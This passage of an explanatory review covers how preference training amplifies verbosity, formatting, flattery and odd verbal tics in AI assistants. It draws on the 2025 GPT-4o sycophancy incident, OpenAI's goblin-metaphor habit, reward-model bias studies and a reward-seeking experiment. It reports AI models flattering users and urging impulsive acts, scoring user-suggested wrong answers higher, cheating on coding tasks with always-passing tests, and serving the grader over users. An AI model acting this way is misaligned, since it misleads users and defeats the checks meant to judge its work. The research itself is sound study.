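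The same kinds of words are overused in languages that Nigerian English could hardly have influenced directly. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini finish 100,000 news sentences in each language. In English, some form of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek suggests that a preference learned mainly from English feedback may spread to words with similar meanings in other languages, so the overuse could still have started with one group of English-speaking raters. But the finding makes more sense if the raters were rewarding a manner, such as sounding important, than if they were rewarding particular dialect words.

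### How training enlarges a small preference

If the 52.4% is right, the standard mathematics of RLHF shows how such a slight preference could produce a habit that readers notice at once.

The reward model usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a score r and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

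P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Rearranging this equation shows that the reward gap r_A − r_B equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A is the abstract with more of the favoured words, the odds are 52.4/47.6, or about 1.10, and the gap is ln(52.4/47.6) ≈ 0.096. At this point the slight preference has produced only a slight difference in score and has not been amplified.

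The growth comes when the assistant is trained to score well. If reward were all that mattered, the best strategy would be to write the higher-scoring version every time, however small the gap. To prevent such extremes, developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the assistant as it was before this stage. For each prompt x, training looks for the distribution of responses π that maximises

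(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the responses y that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study flattery:

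π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues write the penalty as 1/β, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.) Substituting π_ref = π* × Z / e^(r/β) into the objective shows why this is the optimum. The rewards cancel, leaving β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. DPO has no separate reward model, but its inventors derived it from the same solution.

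For two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels as well:

new odds of A over B = reference odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

If β is 0.03, a value chosen only for illustration, the exponent is 0.096/0.03 ≈ 3.2, and e^3.2 is about 25. If the reference model was equally likely to write either version, the trained model writes the wordier one about 96% of the time. Training raises the raters' odds of 1.10 to the power 1/β, here about 33. With β = 1, the trained model would reproduce the raters' 52.4%, and any smaller β exaggerates their preference.

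Real models choose among countless responses rather than two, but the same reasoning applies to groups of responses. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when responses that have it carry a higher average weight e^(r/β) than responses that lack it. The size of the change also depends on the fraction p of the reference model's responses that show the trait. It is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never shows the trait. In this account, optimisation enlarges a preference already in the reward and does not create one.

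### Adding an instruction

Now suppose the user asks for plain words. The instruction is part of the prompt x, so it affects the reference model's probabilities, and it may also affect the reward. Say it divides the reference model's odds of writing the wordy version by twenty. Before preference training, this would cut the wordy version from 50% of responses to about 5%.

What happens after preference training depends on the reward. If the reward model ignores the instruction, the gap still favours the wordy version by 0.096 and training still multiplies the odds by 25. The odds are then 25/20, and the wordy version appears about 55% of the time. If the reward model respects the instruction, so that the gap has the same size but the opposite sign, training divides the odds by 25 instead. The wordy version then appears in about 0.2% of responses. The contrast holds for other values of β,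 but its size changes a great deal:

| β | Odds multiplied or divided by | Wordy version, no instruction | With instruction, reward ignores it | With instruction, reward respects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 0.03 | 25 | 96% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 99% | 86% | 0.04% |

In the 55% case, the instruction still cuts the odds twentyfold, as it did before preference training, but the default is now 96% instead of 50%. In the 0.2% case, the percentage is lower because obeying the instruction earned a higher reward during training, not because the user's sentence was stronger or better written. How strong an instruction appears therefore depends heavily on whether training rewarded following instructions of that kind.

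A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it can in principle learn to penalise disobedience. Whether it does depends on the comparisons used to train it. Few of them may contain a request for plain vocabulary, and a rater who is skimming may not notice when a response ignores one. A word limit is much easier to check, so assistants probably follow instructions about countable features more reliably than instructions about tone, unless the developer has deliberately collected comparisons about tone. The 0.2% may be too pessimistic where raters do notice a violation, since they would probably mark down an obvious one far more heavily than a gap of 0.096 implies.

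For the rating study in their first paper, Juzek and Ward told ChatGPT-3.5 to avoid a list of 42 overused words. They also used a script to check each abstract and have ChatGPT revise it until none of the words remained.

System prompts that don't mention vocabulary seem to have a modest effect on it. In the 34-language study, Juzek ranked words by how much GPT-4.1-mini overused them and repeated the ranking with different system prompts. For English, the rankings under an empty prompt and the usual one, which asked the model to be a useful chat assistant, had a correlation of 0.90. Repeating the test on different sentences gave about 0.99. Switching to a Gemini model, trained by a different company, changed the ranking much more than these prompts did, lowering the correlation to 0.46. A prompt that named the overused words might have worked better.

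### What the calculation leaves out

The gap of 0.096 was measured between whole abstracts. Juzek and Ward deliberately picked extreme pairs, so the two versions differed in many words at once, and possibly in sentence structure too. If five words shared the gap equally, each would account for about 0.019, and training at β = 0.03 would slightly less than double the odds of using any one of them. In Llama, the use of "underscore" rose 29-fold and that of "nuanced" more than 80-fold. Preferences of the measured size can't produce such large increases at that β. Meta's raters may have had stronger preferences, β may have been lower, or training may have gone through several rounds, each starting from the result of the last. SFT may also have contributed to the increases.

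Looking up the β that a company used doesn't settle the matter either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

The formula also describes an optimum that real training does not reach. According to Shapira and colleagues, its assumptions include unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation. In practice, a reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons and may miss a preference as faint as this one or pick up a spurious one. Training usually stops well before the optimum, and because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a change learned on one kind of prompt spreads to others. The direction of the effect has some experimental support, since Shapira and colleagues could predict from reward scores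 whether selecting high-scoring answers would make a model agree with users' mistakes more or less often. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that only measurement can establish the size of the effect.

The exponent also magnifies errors in the rating experiment. Juzek and Ward's regression is compatible with a true preference of about 49% to 55%. At β = 0.03, a model trained on a preference in that range would write the wordy version anywhere from 28% of the time to nearly always. A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same SFT data but different preference data, then count the overused words in each copy's output. Chooi proposes a version of this test with raters from different English-speaking populations.

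## Length, formatting and flattery: what preference scores reward

Length is easier to trace through training than vocabulary, because researchers can measure it exactly in the preference data and the assistant's answers, and compare it with the reward model's scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced it in *A Long Way to Go*, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the answer with more upvotes on a technical forum counted as the better of two. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one from a prompt designed to make it worse. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used it to train a small Llama model that had already been through SFT.

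The answers became longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each bucket. If RLHF had improved the answers in other ways, answers of similar length should have scored higher afterwards. On WebGPT, gains within buckets made up only 2% of the total, and the rest came from longer answers.

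They then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/target − 1|, which depends only on an answer's length and is highest when that length equals the target. Language models standing in for human raters compared the resulting model's answers with those of the original SFT model.

| Preference data | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
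|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is a rough estimate, because few of the WebGPT answers from before and after RLHF were similar in length. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%. The judges may also have favoured long answers, but training for length must have changed something else they liked, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive. When Singhal and colleagues instead picked the longest of eight SFT answers, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-only training.

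WebGPT's raters had only a modest preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The bias was therefore already large before reinforcement learning could amplify it. Balancing the training data can sometimes prevent it. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, RLHF produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to the standard version's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance.

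### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward longer answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480. With an unbiased reward model, the two correct answers should outscore the incorrect one equally often. With an older model, the padded answer outscored the incorrect one more often than the concise answer did. With several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for verbosity, the padded answer did so less often than the concise one, and a short wrong answer sometimes outscored a long right one.

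However, on a broader benchmark, one of the newer reward models still favoured longer answers, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and reward, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Reward models generally preferred long answers in 2023, but by 2026 the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the reward model and the task.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalise at least one kind of hedging. When correct answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing them over incorrect ones fell by 22.6% on average. If companies' own reward models behave similarly, the hedging that users complain about probably comes from elsewhere, such as SFT examples or safety training.

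Correcting length can also introduce a new fault. In an experiment described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the length penalty did not change confidence or accuracy. The paper's explanation is that several superficial features earn reward, so when one is blocked, the model learns to rely on the others. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or overcorrecting.

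### Lists, bold type and emoji

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested formatting by comparing responses that contained a feature, such as bold type, with copies that had it removed. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, favoured the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emoji 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. Human voters in an existing dataset also favoured bold type and lists, though generally less strongly, and showed no preference for emoji. A company that uses a language model to label its preference data may therefore train its assistant to add emoji even though its users have no preference for them.

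Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured the version with a list 51% of the time. That figure rose to 77.5% when they added pairs that differed only in the use of a list, with the list version labelled as preferred, and these pairs made up just 0.7% of the data. The same proportion of bold-type pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. DPO with any of these reward models, including the one trained on the filtered data, made an assistant that already tended to use lists and bold type use them even more.

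Removing formatted examples is a poor remedy for formatting bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), filtering reduced the bias only partly and made the reward model substantially worse on a general benchmark. Two methods that changed the training brought the preference for formatted answers close to 50%.

People aren't necessarily wrong to like lists, and reward models usually agree with them about lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses so that each exaggerated one feature, then compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with people's. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness,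 they disagreed on more than half.

The training data for these reward models shows similar preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models' bias towards lists therefore mostly matches what raters chose, but the models greatly exaggerated the raters' slight preference for jargon.

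### How leaderboards came to adjust for style

Companies also compete for preference votes in public. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. In August 2024, its operators asked why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their answer, which was to add style to the formula:

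P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + c·z)).

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, z measures how the answers differ in style, and c is the effect of that difference on votes. Fitting the scores and c together gives an estimate of how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). The operators treated the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages the same way.

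Length had by far the largest effect. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. When the operators left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent appeal of lists came from their appearing in longer answers.

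The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for formatting alone affected Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length alone. LMSYS acknowledged that the method can't completely separate style from quality. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and some of that improvement may be counted as an effect of length.

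In 2025 the site extended the method to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to classify each chatbot's tone. Arena reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emoji as well lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. The Llama version had already caused a dispute. Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that the site was changing its rules as a result.

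LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the effects of style on votes stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025. These effects do vary with the task, and that August LMArena went back to unadjusted scores for its search leaderboard while it studied how style affected votes there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Scale AI's competing leaderboard also adjusts for style, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

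Arena has continued to add corrections. According to a May 2026 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes collected by inserting comparisons into ordinary chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The site now adjusts for both biases. In June 2026 it added a leaderboard for agents that relies on users' behaviour, such as retries and signs of disapproval, as well as on votes.

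### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that it called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

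OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the weight of each affects the result. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

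This is the company's "early assessment", and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. The incident is therefore good evidence that a change in post-training can make a widely used assistant flatter people within days, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data was the main cause.

OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare results, people seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B tests were badly suited to catching sycophancy. Some expert testers said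 the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

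OpenAI would have had good reason to edit the system prompt before replacing the model however well the prompt worked, so the order of events doesn't show that the prompt failed and retraining succeeded. Editing a system prompt is fast, whereas replacing a model for what were then 500 million weekly users took a day. OpenAI began returning to the old model within about a day of the prompt change, which left little time to see what the prompt could do. Neither account gives a rate of flattery before and after the prompt change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it removed a tenth of the problem or nearly all of it.

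The order shows that OpenAI thought a prompt could help but was unwilling to rely on it alone. That caution makes sense even if the prompt worked well, because the update had changed more than the model's compliments. An instruction against flattery might have stopped the model from calling people brilliant while it still encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI then restored weights it already had instead of training the model again. Users of a hosted assistant can return to an older model only if the company still offers it. For the longer term, OpenAI planned to refine both its training and its system prompts, and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

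### Whether raters reward agreement

The GPT-4o incident suggests that people reward flattery, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* had already reached a similar conclusion about human preference data. More recent experiments show that the effect depends on the kind of flattery and who is judging.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery with prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and reward models favored it at a similar rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Many companies now use AI judges like these to label their preference data, which could make their assistants more flattering than human ratings would. But the rewriting in this experiment exaggerated the flattery, with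 phrases such as "your insightful question". People who dislike that may still prefer an answer that agrees with them more subtly.

Fein and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user on factual questions. They took questions for which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. The suggestion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

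| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The first column should be zero, since each reward model had picked the correct answer when the user made no suggestion. The newer models do better than the old one, which agreed with users about equally often whether the users were right or wrong. But even the best model gave the higher score to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time because the user had suggested it.

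Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal computation. The same method could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreeing is the correct answer when the user is right, so a reward model can't penalize all agreement the way it can penalize padding.

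Fein and colleagues did not train assistants with these open reward models, so the figures show that an incentive to flatter still existed in 2026 but not how often any current assistant flatters its users. Other signals in a company's training can counteract a biased reward model, as OpenAI says its main signal did before the April update.

### The case for these habits

Many people want the answers that developers complain about. Arena's voters preferred longer, warmer answers, and the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data usually chose the answer with a list. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length can also be a sign of quality, because a longer answer may contain more information. An assistant trained to suit only people who write "be brief, no praise" in a project file would probably seem curt to many other users.

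Voters also disagree more than the averages show. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one of its tests from Arena votes in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The preferred tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI also wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

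Part of the complaint about assistants' style is therefore a disagreement between groups of readers, and training on pooled votes tends to favour the majority. Another part may arise because a reader's preferences change with use. Someone may enjoy a warm, thorough answer to a first question but be tired of the same manner by the fortieth, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. LMArena's votes mostly reflect first impressions. In its 2025 data, about 70% of votes were the first in a session, and only 18% of new prompts came from conversations of more than one turn.

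This defence works better for tone and layout than for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which raters sometimes scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The raters presumably did not want false information, but they were more likely to notice that an answer was short than that it was wrong. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to make the same mistake.

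## The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to a reward meant to encourage something else. This explanation went further than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery a year earlier, which named several likely causes but never separated them. Hardly anyone asks a coding assistant for creature metaphors, so this habit is easier to recognise as an accident of training than long or warm answers, which many people want.

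### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how rare "goblin" was before, and nobody found the numbers alarming at the time.

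The increase with GPT-5.4 was bigger, and this time the company traced most of the creature mentions to "Nerdy", one of several preset personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, goblin mentions were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

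The prompt could explain much of that, since a model told to be playful and nerdy may well mention fantasy creatures without any special training. It doesn't explain as well why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher.

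That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the creature outputs scored, though in reinforcement learning even a small gap can grow into a strong habit. The audit also compared whole outputs, not copies that differed only in the creature word, and an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. The Nerdy reward may therefore have favoured goblins themselves, or the playful kind of answer in which they often appear. Either way, the model would learn the word along with the rest of the answer.

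### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The habit could therefore spread beyond the Nerdy personality and still be concentrated there. For example, if the share of responses mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both rates would have risen tenfold, but most of the mentions would still come from Nerdy.

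The habit could spread this way because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, and OpenAI concludes that it transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise is decent evidence, but another part of the same training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, though on small open models, and their goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They had a model answer ordinary requests and mention a goblin in every answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on these answers, each under a different system prompt, and counted how often each copy mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under others. One of the training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy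 prompt.

Models that learned to mention goblins under the Nerdy sentence mostly kept the habit to that prompt, where the rate was on average 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. Models that learned it under "You are a helpful assistant" often mentioned goblins under other prompts too. Qwen did so in 56.0% of responses under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, and Llama in 60.1% and 50.5%. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. By this account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default persona changes that persona, and so changes behaviour under other prompts too. Consistent with this, across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, a habit tended to spread less the further the model's internal state under the training prompt was from its default state, with an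 average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Taken alone, the result for the Nerdy sentence counts against OpenAI's explanation, because a habit rewarded only under such a distinctive prompt should have appeared only under that prompt. A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how the habit could have spread. They first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so again under a specific one. The figures are averages over three specific prompts.

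| Goblin training | Rate under the specific prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a specific prompt barely affected responses under other prompts when the model had no earlier goblin habit. When the model already had the habit, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. OpenAI's models are closer to the second case if their default style already included some of the habit, which reuse of their own outputs would have caused.

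OpenAI attributes the goblin metaphors partly to its reuse of model outputs in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words, so the model produces those words more often. The company then uses model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the next round of training teaches the words directly. These examples need not include the prompt that originally led the model to mention goblins, so a word that began as part of a nerdy persona can end up in the data as an ordinary way to answer a question.

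Copying alone would keep a habit at roughly its old frequency. For goblin metaphors to become more common, something has to favour them each time the loop repeats, such as the Nerdy reward or a person or model choosing the livelier outputs for the SFT data. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", but it doesn't report how many there were or how often goblins would have appeared in the model's outputs without those examples.

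This would explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Its training data included the examples, and its reinforcement learning probably still included the faulty reward. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena as confirming the trend in its own traffic, where the models ran without any instruction about creatures.

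### Four remedies, one of them a prompt

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If that personality produced two-thirds of the mentions, retiring it should have cut them by about two-thirds without any retraining. So changing the prompt had a large effect, but it did so by removing an instruction that encouraged the metaphors. The tendency in the weights would have remained, as would the third of mentions that came from other responses.

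For its next two remedies, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. Either step alone could have let the words return, because a model could still learn them from old outputs after the reward was gone, and the reward could revive them in a model trained on filtered data. A word filter also works only for words that someone has noticed. Further searching showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out every animal would have removed good examples.

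Zhao and colleagues tested another way to contain a habit, by penalising the model during fine-tuning if its responses without a system prompt changed. Qwen trained on goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt with this penalty still mentioned them in 61.0% of responses under that prompt. Under other prompts, it mentioned them in 4.5% of responses, compared with 39.4% without the penalty. If the method also works on much larger models, a developer could use something similar to train a playful personality without changing the assistant for users who haven't chosen that personality.

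All of this came too late to help GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's employees began testing it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to the developer prompt. The sentence, which Willison (2026) quotes from the published Codex files, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and allows an exception only when the creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, Nik Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that the model's habit of mentioning goblins was one reason for the ban.

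The sentence appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. It may have been repeated because once was not enough, or the repetition may be an accident of how the file is put together. Another line in the same prompt, printed in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, requires the tone of the final answer to match the model's personality.

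OpenAI used the prompt as a stopgap, then changed the training to fix the problem. As with GPT-4o, that order is weak evidence of how well the prompt worked. OpenAI evidently trusted the sentence enough to ship the product with it, but gives no compliance rate for the ban and no rate without the ban for comparison.

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with every line mentioning goblins deleted from its instructions, so anyone could have compared the model's behaviour with and without those lines. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports the closest test to this, which put short questions to five GPT models ten times each, with and without the full Codex prompt. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the prompt and GPT-5.4 did so three times, but neither gave that answer with the prompt. GPT-5.5, the model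 the goblin ban was written for, didn't say it in either condition, and it never brought up goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The test can't show how well the ban worked on GPT-5.5, because the model didn't mention goblins even without the prompt.

The post took how rarely goblins appeared as evidence that they didn't come from RLHF, but OpenAI's explanation soon made that look wrong. A trained habit needn't show up in every context, and single questions about goblins are a poor test of what a model does in long coding sessions, where it chooses its own metaphors. One reader replied that GPT-5.5 had mentioned goblins every other turn in a conversation where the instructions asked for a wry sense of humour and the reader had said the goblins were welcome.

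Zhao and colleagues nearly supplied the missing number. They counted goblins under several prompts, including OpenAI's ban, but report only the average over all of them. Two of their other experiments, neither of them about style, show how much the effect of a prohibition can vary, even in the same small model. In one, fine-tuning taught Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, and a system prompt telling it to refuse them cut acceptance from 100% to 26.2%. In the other experiment, reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat on programming problems by writing its own test that always passes, and a system prompt telling it not to cheat had no visible effect. It cheated 53.6% of the time with that prompt and 41.8% with no system prompt, a difference within the variation between training runs.

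The training remedies also lack a published result. OpenAI's figures end with GPT-5.5, whose training began too early to benefit fully, so they include no model trained from the start without the reward and the creature examples. The case is therefore strong evidence that training produced the habit, but much weaker evidence that training removed it. Testing the remedies properly would require figures for later models, such as GPT-6.

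### Habits and beliefs about the grader

A model can repeat a rewarded habit without any idea that it was rewarded. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards, and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It would give an assistant a different reason to ignore a style instruction, since the model might write in whatever style it believes will score well.

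Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that serves the grader and a model that serves the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore made models believe that graders and users want different things, by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. Describing the conflict in a prompt would have been unreliable, because models may disbelieve it or treat it as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one transcript when it chose the users' style. In one example, the documents say that OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite way. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

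The experiment used three features of Python code for which neither option is correct: building a list in one line or with a loop, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail at once. Besides the grader, the parties were the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. These four parties form six pairs, so three features and two directions gave 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints. The checkpoints all came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

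For a feature f, let R₁ be the share of programs with f when the grader supposedly wants f and the other party wants the opposite, and let R₂ be the share when the preferences are swapped. The measure is the gap in log-odds:

gap = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

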